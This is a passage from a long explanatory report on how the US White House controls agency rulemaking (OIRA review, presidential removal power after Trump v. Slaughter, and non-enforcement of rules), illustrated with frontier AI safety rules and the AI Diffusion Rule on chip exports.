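A return is the closest thing OIRA has to a formal veto. The administrator sends the draft back to the agency with a letter, usually public, explaining what is wrong, such as weak analysis or a conflict with the president's policies. Ballotpedia records no returns in more than 4,300 reviews between January 2017 and January 2026. OIRA has not needed them because an agency that knows its draft will fail can withdraw it, and a withdrawal requires no public explanation.

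Once OIRA clears a draft, the agency can't make substantive changes before publication without sending it back. It can still revise a proposed rule in response to public comments, but then OIRA reviews the final version.

### When Congress has set a deadline

In 1984 Congress gave EPA until 1 March 1985 to issue standards for underground hazardous waste tanks that inspectors could not enter. EPA missed the deadline, and its draft then spent weeks at OMB while officials argued over how strict it should be. The Environmental Defense Fund sued both EPA and OMB.

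In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), a federal trial judge in Washington held that OMB could not use its review to delay a rule past a deadline set by Congress, and that it had no authority to hold a rule once the deadline had passed. OMB had extended its review of 86 out of 169 EPA rules with statutory or court deadlines, which suggested a habit. The judge set a new date for the rule in the case, which set standards for tanks. But he refused to ban OMB from reviewing such rules while there was still time before the deadline, out of respect for the president's power to supervise his officials.

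This decision sets the clearest legal limit on central review, although a trial court's decision does not bind other judges. The case was partly easy because Reagan's order itself made an exception for deadlines. Clinton's order has a similar exception, which is why some of the reviews in the table ended early. But the decision limits review only where Congress has set a deadline. Congress set none for the 2024 proposal to require reports from frontier developers, so OIRA could have kept it for as long as the president wanted.

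### Commissions that vote in public

Executive Order 14215 brought the independent agencies under review, and Clark gave them until 21 April 2025 to comply in full. Their reviews follow the same steps, but most commissions were not designed to go through that process.

A cabinet secretary can agree to a change over the phone, but a commission needs a majority to approve its text. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 also generally requires an open meeting whenever enough members to make a decision deliberate on official business. Clark's answer relied on a 2019 Justice Department opinion, which concluded that talks between OIRA and a commission's staff or chairman are not a "meeting". Under his approach, the staff negotiate in private and the members then adopt all the changes in "a single concluding vote". Clark also told commissions to stop releasing drafts before review is over unless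 a statute requires it, and said that commissioners who comment on an earlier vote should say only that they voted to send a draft to OIRA.

The members therefore have less to bargain with. If one of them wins a substantive amendment at the final vote, the commission has to send the text back to OIRA. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Communications Daily that OIRA might overrule a compromise a chairman had negotiated with a colleague. Sharon Block, an acting head of OIRA under Biden, expected the back-and-forth to be "cumbersome". Paul Ray, who ran the office in Trump's first term, was less worried. He thought review could add weeks or even months, but that this was far less time than agencies spend drafting proposals and answering comments, and that coordination was worth the wait.

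OIRA's records indicate that the agencies have complied. On 22 May 2025 OIRA finished its first review of an FCC rule since 1982. Its list from July 2026 includes drafts from the FCC, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The FTC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission appear in OIRA's *Executive Order Review Search Results* for 20 November. Five days later, according to OIRA, three bank and credit union regulators each submitted a rule on money laundering, the kind of overlap that central review is supposed to reduce.

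Ray's estimate of the delay looks too low for some of these drafts. When OIRA compiled its July list, one FCC proposal, on alternatives to satellite navigation, had been waiting for 139 days, since 2 March. A final rule from the nuclear regulator arrived on 8 September 2025 and was still pending about a year later. The queue has also grown, from 98 drafts in early February 2026 to 181 in late November. The new agencies and the administration's large programme of repeals probably each account for part of the increase.

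Until the summer of 2026, a commissioner could perhaps have refused to take part in White House review and relied on for-cause protection to keep the job. The Supreme Court removed that option at the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter*. *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (National Law Review, 2026) concludes that the president can now enforce the review requirement by dismissing commissioners who ignore it. Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register) also lets the OMB director stop a commission from spending money on particular activities, so long as the restriction is lawful.

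### Counting the benefits of an AI safety rule

For an economically significant rule, the agency has to follow Circular A-4, OMB's manual on regulatory analysis. The agency first identifies the problem, often a market failure such as harm that companies cause to people who aren't their customers. It then predicts what would happen without the rule and measures the costs and benefits of the rule and its main alternatives against that baseline. It discounts future costs and benefits at 3 and 7 per cent a year, so a harm avoided later counts for less than one avoided now.

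This works fairly well for a car safety rule because thousands of crashes a year provide data, but there is no comparable data for a rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe.

In a hypothetical case, Commerce wants to require developers of the largest AI models to test them for dangerous capabilities and fix any problems they find before release. The rule would cost ten companies $40 million a year each, or $400 million a year in total. Commerce assumes that a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, including deaths counted at the dollar value regulators normally use. The rule's yearly benefit is that harm multiplied by the amount the rule lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe. All figures here and below are invented.

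| Reduction in the yearly chance | Expected yearly benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 billion | +$4.6 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 million | +$100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 million | −$350 million |

The rule breaks even at a reduction of 1 in 12,500. Serious people disagree about the risk by far more than the difference between these rows, and nobody has data to settle the matter. A reviewer can therefore accept 1 in 10,000 as a cautious estimate or dismiss it as speculation, depending on whether they like the rule.

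The other inputs are nearly as uncertain. If eight of the ten companies would have done the tests anyway, the rule costs only $80 million a year, and its benefit also shrinks by an unknown amount. If the danger is distant, the estimate also depends on the discount rate. Harm of $5 trillion thirty years from now is worth about $2.1 trillion today at 3 per cent, but about $660 billion at 7 per cent.

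A rule that only requires reports is even harder to defend in these terms. Clark notes that safety information makes nobody safer by itself. It helps only if somebody acts on it, and the agency then has to count the cost of that action too. For the 2024 reporting proposal, BIS would have needed to estimate how often a bad test result would lead the government or a developer to do something useful.

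Such a rule can still clear review. Executive Order 12866 recognises that some benefits are difficult to quantify, and Circular A-4 allows a break-even analysis like the one above, in which the agency shows how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule's costs and argues that it probably is that large. The Department of Homeland Security has justified rules against terrorist attacks in this way. But whether the benefit is likely to be large enough is a matter of judgement, and central review gives the White House a large say in it.

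### Ten old rules for one new one

In January 2025 President Trump added a second test with Executive Order 14192, which requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules or guidance documents to eliminate whenever they issue a new rule. The savings from the repeals must also "significantly" exceed the cost of new rules, as The Jackpot's *Trump's Deregulatory Sweep* explains. Clark told the independent agencies that the order applies to them too, unless a statute exempts them or forbids it.

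The accounting includes costs but not benefits. In the invented case above, Commerce would have to report the full cost of $400 million a year, with no offset for the $500 million in expected benefits. Even if the rule were certain to prevent a catastrophe, the department would still have to find ten things to repeal and more than $400 million a year in savings. This would be awkward for a new AI regulator, which would have no old rules of its own to repeal.

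The order exempts national security rules from review. A rule aimed at stolen model weights or AI-designed weapons could plausibly qualify, but an FTC rule on misleading chatbots almost certainly could not. The order also applies only as far as the law permits, so an agency can't use it to refuse to issue a rule that Congress has required.

The White House does not seem to enforce the ten-for-one ratio rule by rule. In April 2026 Trump wrote that many agencies were exceeding the goal, but Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* finds that recent announcements highlight individual repeals and total savings without showing that anyone has met the requirement. The institute favours deregulation, so it has no obvious reason to play down the programme. A president who wanted an AI safety rule could easily find repeals to offset it, since OIRA's July 2026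 plan lists 702 deregulatory actions, up from 482 the year before, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (2026). The order is more useful to a president who opposes such a rule, because it gives OIRA a reason to refuse the rule regardless of its merits.

Repeals also move faster. In October 2025, Clark cut the maximum review time for deregulatory actions from 120 days to 28, or to 14 if the agency considers the old rule plainly unlawful. If both limits hold, OIRA could take four months to review an AI rule but only two weeks to review its repeal. Dobkin and colleagues report Dudley's concern that the shorter deadlines would weaken analysis, coordination and accountability.

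### Coordinator or bottleneck?

The best-known argument about OIRA is between two law professors who served under Obama. Cass Sunstein ran the office from 2009 to 2012. Lisa Heinzerling worked at EPA in 2009 and 2010, where she headed the policy office that dealt with him.

In *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013), Sunstein describes OIRA as mostly gathering information. No single agency knows everything relevant to a complicated rule, so OIRA collects what the others know and makes sure someone answers their objections. Costs and benefits matter, he writes, but they don't dominate most reviews. In his account, OIRA itself rarely blocks a rule, and delays usually occur because another department has raised a serious problem that the agency hasn't yet solved.

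Heinzerling gives a much more critical account in *Inside EPA* (2014). She saw OIRA demand to review rules that hardly seemed significant and keep them long after the time limit. The unlimited extension is supposed to come at the request of the agency's head, but she writes that OIRA would call the agency and ask it to make the request, and officials understood that they should agree. Rules could sit for years without anyone at EPA knowing who in the White House objected, or why. Congress had given these decisions to EPA's administrator, but she thought people with no legal responsibility for the result were taking them over.

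Sunstein replies that critics blame OIRA for objections that often come from other cabinet departments or the president's senior advisers. He argues that these officials have every right to be heard and that an agency working alone can be wrong. Heinzerling answers that nobody can check this. If the exchanges are secret, the public can't tell an expert's correction from a political adviser's wish to avoid trouble. Sunstein has also described OIRA's power in stronger terms, writing in *Trump seeks tighter rein on agencies like the SEC*, a Financial Planning column on extending review to commissions, that OIRA has authority to "veto" the most important rules.

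The figures on delay support both of them up to a point. Curtis Copeland's *Length of Rule Reviews by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* (2013), written for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, drew on OIRA's records and interviews with senior agency staff. It found that reviews took 51 days on average from 1994 to 2011, well inside the limit. The average rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 in the first half of 2013. Agency staff told Copeland that the White House had held back costly or controversial rules before the 2012 election. A draft rule on silica dust, which causes lung disease in construction workers, spent two and a half years at OIRA before the Labor Department could propose it in 2013.

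Reviews are faster now, but *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) puts the typical review at roughly two and a half months, longer than in 1991–93, when OIRA handled far more rules. Averages like these probably understate the worst delays, because they include only completed reviews and don't count time before the agency formally submits its draft. Copeland's interviewees described informal reviews before formal submission, and Clark encourages agencies to consult OIRA early.

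So Sunstein is probably right about ordinary rules, and Heinzerling about controversial ones. A binding safety rule for frontier AI would be politically prominent and expensive for a few powerful companies, so it would resemble the silica rule far more than a routine update to Medicare payments.

It is harder to tell how much OIRA changes, because "cleared with changes" can mean a corrected sentence or an abandoned requirement. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 85 health, safety and environmental rules that had been through review and found that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of them. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), a study of more than 1,500 reviewed rules by Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee, found that rules changed more when interest groups had lobbied OMB about them. Change was also more likely where only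 business groups had lobbied, but not where only public interest groups had. Companies may choose to lobby on the rules that are easiest to change, and the statistics can only partly correct for that. Still, frontier developers can afford to send people to OIRA's meetings.

Anyone can see how review changed a rule by asking OIRA for the draft the agency first submitted and comparing it with the published text. OIRA releases that draft only after the agency has made the rule public. If the agency withdraws the draft instead, there may never be a public text to compare it with. OIRA also releases letters between its senior officials and the agency's, but not the comments from other departments.

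## Can the president dictate a rule's content and fire officials who refuse?

When OIRA and an agency can't agree on a draft, the agency's head still has to sign the rule before it can bind anyone. A president who wants a different text can order the official to sign it, or dismiss the official and appoint someone more willing. Such an order assumes that the decision is legally the president's, a disputed power that lawyers call directive authority. The Supreme Court made the power to dismiss very broad in June 2026, but it has never squarely decided whether a president has directive authority over ordinary rules.

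Most officials obey the president's orders whether or not the law gives him directive authority, so the distinction matters mainly when one refuses. If he has that authority, he can overrule her and the rule he wants is valid. Otherwise, her decision stands until he removes her, which takes time, draws publicity and may lead to a fight with the Senate over her successor.

### Jackson's bank deposits and Roosevelt's helium

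Andrew Jackson faced this problem in 1833, when he wanted to take the government's money out of the Bank of the United States. The statute required the money to stay there unless the Secretary of the Treasury ordered otherwise. As Strauss (2007) recounts in *Overseer, or “The Decider”?*, the secretary, Louis McLane, decided against moving the money, so Jackson replaced him with William Duane. Duane also refused, arguing that Congress had left the decision to him. Jackson dismissed him and appointed Roger Taney, who gave the order almost at once. The Senate censured Jackson and refused to confirm Taney as secretary.

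Jackson got the order he wanted, but he never claimed that he could sign it himself. Taney had taken the same view as attorney general in 1831, in a case about stolen jewels. He advised Jackson that the president could lawfully tell a federal prosecutor to drop the case, but that if the prosecutor refused, the case would continue for as long as that prosecutor stayed in office.

A century later, before the United States entered the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt wanted to sell helium to Germany. Robert Jackson, one of his senior lawyers, told him that the decision belonged to the Secretary of the Interior, Harold Ickes, who would not allow the sale. Roosevelt could have fired Ickes, but preferred to keep him and give up the sale.

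These episodes are good evidence of what those presidents and their lawyers believed, but they don't prove they were right. Attorneys general disagreed about it throughout the nineteenth century. William Wirt wrote in 1823 that a president who performed a duty assigned to someone else would himself break the law. Caleb Cushing wrote in 1855 that no department head could lawfully act against the president's will.

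### Whose decision is it when a statute names an official?

Nearly everyone in the modern debate accepts that a president needs legal authority to make binding policy. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Congress has authorised many rules, usually by giving a named official the power to make them. The dispute is about whether this also gives the president that power.

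Supporters of the "unitary executive" theory argue that the president always has the final say, even when Congress assigns a decision to another official. They reason that the Constitution vests the executive power in one president, and carrying out a statute is an exercise of that power. *The DIY Unitary Executive* (2021) explains that they consider the power to remove agency heads necessary for this control to be effective. Critics point out that the Constitution mentions the "duties" of other officers and lets the president require their written opinions. They argue that it would be odd to list this modest right if he could already make every decision himself.

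Kagan (2001), in *Presidential Administration*, reached a similar practical result by a narrower route. Elena Kagan was then a law professor who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, and she is now a Supreme Court justice. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Congress may give a decision to an official alone, and if it does, the president has to respect that.
2. Most statutes that name a department head don't say whether Congress wanted to exclude the president.
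3. Congress knows that these officials work for the president, so courts should normally read such statutes as leaving him the last word.
4. Where Congress's intent is uncertain, this reading also makes for better government, because voters can hold one person responsible and he can coordinate agencies that would otherwise work at cross purposes.

She excluded independent agencies, since Congress had plainly tried to limit the president's control over them. She also admitted that her position contradicted the conventional view among administrative lawyers.

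Kagan was defending what Clinton had done. In 1998, for example, Clinton told the Labor Secretary to propose rules on how health plans handle appeals when they refuse to pay. He ordered final rules only after the public had commented, as the APA requires. He was much more careful with independent agencies. When he wanted the FTC to study how companies marketed violent entertainment to children, he wrote it a letter asking for help.

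Step three is the weakest part of the argument. Kevin Stack attacked it in *The President's Statutory Powers to Administer the Laws* (2006). Congress sometimes gives a power to the president by name, and sometimes to an official acting with the president's approval or under his direction. The words about approval or direction would be unnecessary if a grant to an official already included the president. Stack therefore infers that the president has the power to direct an official only where the statute names the president.

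Strauss reaches the same result mainly from the structure of government. When Congress assigns a decision to the head of EPA, Congress and the courts may oversee how the official makes it, but they may not make it themselves. Strauss thinks the president is in a similar position, though presidential oversight is closer and more political. The president can demand information, argue for a policy and dismiss the official, but his duty to see the laws carried out also covers the law that assigns the decision to that official.

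Strauss's critics fairly reply that a stubborn official could frustrate an elected president. Strauss takes this seriously, quoting a fear that Congress might give officials so much power that the president became a figurehead. But a president can still dismiss such an official, as Jackson dismissed Duane in 1833.

History also counts against Kagan's reading of statutes. *The Making of Presidential Administration* (Ahmed, Menand and Rosenblum, 2024) argues that for most of American history presidents drew their authority over agencies largely from statutes, and that the White House could take part in rulemaking only where the law gave it a role. If that is right, the Congresses that wrote the older regulatory statutes had little reason to think naming an official would put the president in charge.

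The theories give different answers for AI, depending on whom the statute names. The table shows who would make the final decision under each.

| Statute names | Unitary executive | Kagan | Strauss and Stack | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president | President | President | President | Demanding reports under the Defense Production Act |
| A department head | President | President, unless Congress wanted the official to decide alone | Department head | Halting a dangerous system under the proposed FRONTIER Act |
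| An independent commission | President | Commission | Commission | FTC rules on unfair or deceptive practices |

The 2024 proposal to require reports from frontier developers relied on the Defense Production Act, so the president could have decided its content himself under all of these theories. He would have had much less support for dictating the content of an FTC rule on chatbots.

### What the courts have said about orders to officials

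The oldest important case is *Kendall v. United States* (1838). Congress had directed the Postmaster General, Amos Kendall, to credit some mail contractors with whatever sum another official found they were owed. Kendall refused to credit the full amount. The Supreme Court held that he had to credit all of it, and rejected the idea that every executive officer is under the president's exclusive direction. The Court said it would be "an alarming doctrine" that Congress could not impose a duty on such an officer.

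However, the statute specified exactly what Kendall had to do, and no modern theory lets a president order an official to break the law. An official would have far more discretion over a rule on AI testing, so the case doesn't settle who should exercise that discretion.

*Myers v. United States* (1926) is more helpful but supports both sides. Woodrow Wilson had fired the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. Chief Justice Taft held that the statute was unconstitutional and wrote that the president has "general administrative control" of those executing the laws. But he added that Congress might assign some duties so specifically to one officer that it would be doubtful whether the president could overrule that officer's reading of them. This passage was not part of the holding, but Kagan thought it implied that Congress could limit the president's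 power to direct officials even where it could not limit his power to fire them.

Courts have been fairly tolerant of presidents who press an agency in private. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's pollution standards for new coal-fired power plants, even though EPA officials had met President Jimmy Carter and his staff after the comment period closed. An environmental group had complained that the agency kept the meeting out of the public record. The court reasoned that a president must be able to supervise his officials' policies. It acknowledged that his pressure might change a rule in ways courts could not police, but it still required the rule to have enough factual support in the record.

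Judges are stricter about White House pressure when an agency decides a particular case after a formal hearing. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), environmental groups alleged that the White House had secretly pressed committee members to exempt timber sales from the Endangered Species Act. According to Strauss, the Ninth Circuit held that the president and his staff had to obey the APA's ban on private contacts in such proceedings, even though he could have dismissed nearly all of the members. The same protection would probably cover an AI regulator deciding licence applications at formal hearings, but not one writing a general rule.

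### The president's reading of the law

President Trump's Executive Order 14215 brought independent agencies into OIRA review. Under the order, the opinions of the president and the attorney general on questions of law are also "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Nobody in the executive branch may present a contrary reading as the government's position, whether in a rule, in guidance or in court, unless the president allows it or the attorney general does so in writing.

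The idea is partly old, since executive departments have long treated the attorney general's formal opinions as binding. A government whose lawyers argued against each other would be hard to run. The change is bigger for commissions such as the FTC, which used to decide for themselves how to interpret the statutes they enforce.

The section covers only questions of law, but questions of fact or policy can easily be recast as legal ones. If a statute requires "adequate" tests of AI models, an official might treat adequacy as a technical matter for her staff. The attorney general could then issue an opinion that a test is adequate as long as the developer considers it so. The official would have to write her rule around that definition, although nobody had formally told her what to put in it.

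An opinion of this kind doesn't bind a court. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to an agency merely because the text is ambiguous. The Supreme Court had already rejected an attorney general's reading in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), when he tried to stop doctors from prescribing drugs under Oregon's assisted dying law, because Congress had not given him the power to decide that question. Executive Order 14215 also disclaims any effect on authority that the law gives to an agency or its head. The official could therefore argue that she keeps the final decision, but she would be arguing this to the people who could fire her.

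### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In January 2025 the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. Its Democratic chair resigned a few weeks later, as is customary when the presidency changes hands, which left the commission evenly split. In March, Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He didn't accuse them of any of these, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

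Slaughter sued and won in the trial court, and an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. Both courts relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision about the same commission and the same statutory wording. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, over policy. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. The justices held that Congress could protect FTC members from being fired without cause because their work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and they exercised no part of the executive power. Congress went on to create dozens of similar bodies.

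On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Constitution doesn't mention a power to dismiss officials, so Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, derived one from its structure. He reasoned that executive power belongs to the president alone, who can't do all the work himself, so those who do it for him must answer to him. If the president couldn't dismiss them, they could use his power against his wishes, and voters wouldn't know whom to blame. Roberts also relied on the First Congress, which set up the first departments in 1789 on the assumption that the president could remove their heads.

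Roberts then reasoned that the FTC's work is executive because the agency issues rules with the force of law, such as those defining unfair or deceptive practices. It also investigates businesses, decides cases against them in its own proceedings, and sues companies in federal court, sometimes for billions of dollars. Under his general test, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties.

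That left very little of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts wrote that the decision now covered only bodies with no executive power, and that if anything more remained of it, "we overrule it". Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on the old rule for ninety years when it designed agencies. Roberts answered that Congress had used the rule to take power that belonged to the president. He quoted a 2001 article by Justice Kagan, one of the dissenters, on how insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's control over it.

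Under this test, a commission that licensed AI models, wrote binding safety standards or fined developers would clearly be exercising executive power. Congress could probably still limit the president's power to fire the members of a body that only studied frontier AI and reported to Congress, because Roberts distinguished the powers to investigate and inform from the power to enforce.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the consequences. Congress had given independent agencies broad powers to make rules and decide cases, perhaps because it thought the president could not control them, but now he can. A company out of favour with the White House might escape an investigation by one agency only to face a new rule from another. Gorsuch doubted that Congress could easily take these powers back, because a president would veto the attempt. He wanted the courts to reduce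 them instead, by enforcing limits on how much lawmaking power Congress can give away and by demanding clear authority for major rules.

Gorsuch's solution would be awkward for AI policy, since agencies have to rely on broad old statutes. If other justices adopt it, a president would have more control over the agencies that use those statutes, but the agencies could do less with them.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that *Humphrey's Executor* should have decided the case, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built much of the government on it. She read the 1789 debate as being about whether the president needed the Senate's consent to dismiss someone, and said it didn't settle whether Congress could limit his reasons. She also warned that other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. Congress allowed no more than three of the FTC's five members to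 come from one party, but a president can get around this limit by firing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty. At the time of the ruling, only two commissioners remained.

Sotomayor seems to have the stronger argument about 1789. She cites scholars who broadly support presidential power but agree that the First Congress did not decide whether it could restrict removals. Roberts replied that Congress can't limit a power the Constitution gives the president, but that assumes much of what he needed to prove. He is more convincing about the FTC. It is hard to argue that an agency that writes binding rules and takes companies to court has no executive power, and Sotomayor made little attempt to do so.

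The ruling itself covers only the FTC. But the Congressional Research Service concludes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. It also notes that Congress could respond by taking powers back or changing how commissions vote.

The majority left several groups of officials for later cases. Roberts reserved the question of specialist courts such as the Tax Court. He didn't discuss "inferior officers", who work under an agency head and are often appointed by that person rather than the president. Earlier decisions let Congress protect some of them from removal, and civil service protections rest partly on the same decisions. Jones Day, in *SCOTUS* (2026), expects lawyers to argue that the president's removal power also extends to these people. Sotomayor thought the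 majority's logic offered them little reassurance, since Roberts had quoted James Madison on a chain of dependence that runs down to the "lowest officers".

This could matter a great deal for AI rules, because an official below the agency head usually runs the testing programme, chooses the outside experts and decides which results go into the record. A president who could dismiss that official directly would not need to persuade the agency head.

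### Why the Federal Reserve was different

The justices decided *Trump v. Cook* the same day. The case concerned a member of the Federal Reserve Board, which runs the central bank. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) summarizes the facts. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, whose term runs to 2038. As cause, he accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she took office, which she denies.

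The justices ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued, because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to answer the accusation. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined the three justices appointed by Democrats, according to Lucas's *High Court Makes High-Stakes Ruling in Federal Reserve Case* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the majority also upheld the for-cause removal protection as constitutional.

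The majority relied on history. Early Congresses created the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced the money supply and were largely free of presidential control. The founders feared what might happen if people even suspected politicians of manipulating money. Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as part of that tradition.

But today's Federal Reserve does much more than set interest rates. Sotomayor pointed out that it can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks much like the FTC enforcement power that Roberts called executive. Jones Day also considers it an open question how much executive power the Federal Reserve can use and still keep its protection from removal. The exception is unlikely to help an AI regulator anyway. Congress could copy the Federal Reserve's long terms and its wording on removal, but no independent body was set up in the 1790s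 to oversee anything much like AI.

### Does the power to fire include the power to sign?

In *Slaughter*, Roberts wrote that the officers in question "exercise the President's power, not their own". That sentence is very useful to supporters of directive authority, who can argue that if the power belongs to the president, he should not need anyone else's signature.

But Roberts drew a narrower conclusion, that the president must be able to remove these officials. He described dismissal as the way to keep officials accountable when they use the president's power against his wishes, so he evidently thought they could use it that way. The ruling did not transfer the FTC's powers to the White House. In earlier removal cases, the Supreme Court struck out the removal protection and left the rest of the statute in force. If it does the same here, the FTC Act will still give the power to make rules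 to the commission, and a president who wants a rule will still need a majority of commissioners to vote for it.

Kagan's old article contains one of the best arguments against reading too much into *Slaughter*. She rejected the claim that if a president can fire an official at will, Congress can't stop him from giving that official orders. Congress could let him fire the official without letting him make the official's decisions, she argued, so he would have to carry out the dismissal to get his way. Strauss makes the same distinction, with Duane and Ickes as his examples.

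She read statutes as letting the president direct agencies unless Congress showed that it wanted them to be independent. The clause that protected FTC commissioners from being fired is no longer valid, but it is still good evidence that Congress wanted the commission to be independent in 1914. So under her theory, the president could now fire commissioners for refusing an order that he had no legal power to give.

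Courts also have a practical reason to be cautious. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under the APA. If he could issue a rule in his own name, people affected by it might lose their right to comment and much of their ability to challenge it. Clinton avoided this problem by voluntarily having agencies follow the usual steps.

The Supreme Court's current majority would probably be more sympathetic to directive authority than any earlier one, given how Roberts described the president's power. But it may not have to decide the question soon, because a president who can fire a commissioner rarely needs to prove that he has the legal power to make her decisions himself. Trump has already gone further than Clinton did in his politely worded letters, including by asking the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission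 to act against state AI laws.

### An order to weaken an AI testing rule

Suppose Congress has told the Secretary of Commerce to require "adequate" tests for dangerous capabilities before a developer releases a very large model. In a trial, her department plants 20 dangerous capabilities in test models. Expert testers find 17, while the developers' automated tests find 4. She drafts a rule that requires expert testing. The president thinks this will slow American companies and orders her to accept automated tests instead.

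*Sierra Club v. Costle* allows him to argue with her, in private and through OIRA. He may be right that there are too few expert testers, or that the tests would delay harmless products for months. If the record supports those concerns, she could lawfully limit expert testing to the most capable models and explain why.

She would have a harder time defending what he actually asked for. The attorney general can tell her what "adequate" means, and Executive Order 14215 would require her to accept that interpretation, but a legal opinion cannot change a figure of 4 to 17. Saying that the president insisted would not be enough either. Strauss discusses *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. EPA*, in which a court rejected EPA's explanation that its choice best answered comments from members of Congress. Statutes set out the factors an agency should consider, which do not usually include political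 pressure.

Courts do give a president's order some weight. In *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012), the D.C. Circuit let the National Institutes of Health disregard comments opposing all research on embryonic stem cells, because Barack Obama had ordered the agency to support such research where the law allowed. That order settled a question of values that Congress had left open. The president could similarly tell the secretary to put more weight on speed or cost. But whether automated tests find dangerous capabilities is a question of fact, so she would still have to address the trial's results.

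If she refuses, he can fire her the same day, as he could have before *Slaughter*. Congress once required the Senate's consent for dismissing most officers, but it repealed that law in 1887, and cabinet secretaries today have no protection from dismissal. After *Slaughter*, he could also fire FTC members who voted for a similar rule, though he would need enough willing commissioners left to pass his own version.

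If the president fires the secretary, her successor still has the same trial results, and any developer or campaign group that sues can show them to the judge. The successor could sign the weak rule and hope it survives in court. He could order a new trial and propose the rule again, which would be slower but much safer if the results were different. Or he could leave the draft unsigned, which is the easiest option if Congress set no deadline.

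If the president signed the weak rule himself, anyone who sued over it could argue that the wrong person had made the decision. Under the theories of Strauss and Stack, the rule would be invalid because Congress gave the decision to the secretary. Kagan's theory would probably let the president decide, and the unitary theory certainly would, but the evidence would still have to support the rule. Given the legal risk, a careful White House lawyer would advise him to find a secretary who will sign it.

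Most secretaries would sign the rule rather than refuse and risk being fired, and their staff would write the best explanation they could. A judge would see the finished rule and the record behind it, but perhaps not the president's order. The challengers' chances would then depend heavily on whether career staff had put the trial results in the record before the order arrived. Those staff are becoming easier to replace. Gorsuch noted in his concurrence that the government had moved in 2026 to remove ordinary protection against dismissal from tens of thousands more positions in executive departments and independent agencies.

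## Can the executive drop a rule without repealing it?

Repealing a rule already in force normally requires another round of notice and comment. Telling officials not to apply it, which lawyers call non-enforcement, is much quicker. A president can often keep this up for years, but the rule remains law and a later government can start applying it again. The fullest example in AI policy is the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal it until November 2026.

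### What the AI Diffusion Rule required

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Joe Biden left office. The United States already restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The new rule extended licensing worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains. Tier 1, a group of close allies, was exempt. BIS would normally approve applications for Tier 2, which covered most other countries, and refuse those for Tier 3, which included China.

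Smaller orders did not need a licence. WilmerHale puts the limit at more than twice the computing power that triggers the November 2026 rule on remote access. That threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so an order of more than 1,500 H100s could have gone through without a licence.

BIS also created a control on the weights of the most advanced "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the 2024 proposed reporting rule for frontier developers. Exporters had to treat some training of these models as a warning sign and check whether the finished weights could lawfully be sent where the customer wanted them.

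The rule took legal effect at once, but companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 for the rest. Nvidia and AMD argued that it would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they couldn't count on America for AI. The European Commission objected to some EU countries being in the second tier, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

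### Eighteen months on the books

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, Commerce issued a press release calling the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It promised a replacement and said officials had orders not to enforce the rule. Commerce "announced" a rescission in the web version of the release but "initiated" one in the PDF. ABC News reported that the department had rescinded the rule. But the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, because Commerce had not published an amendment.

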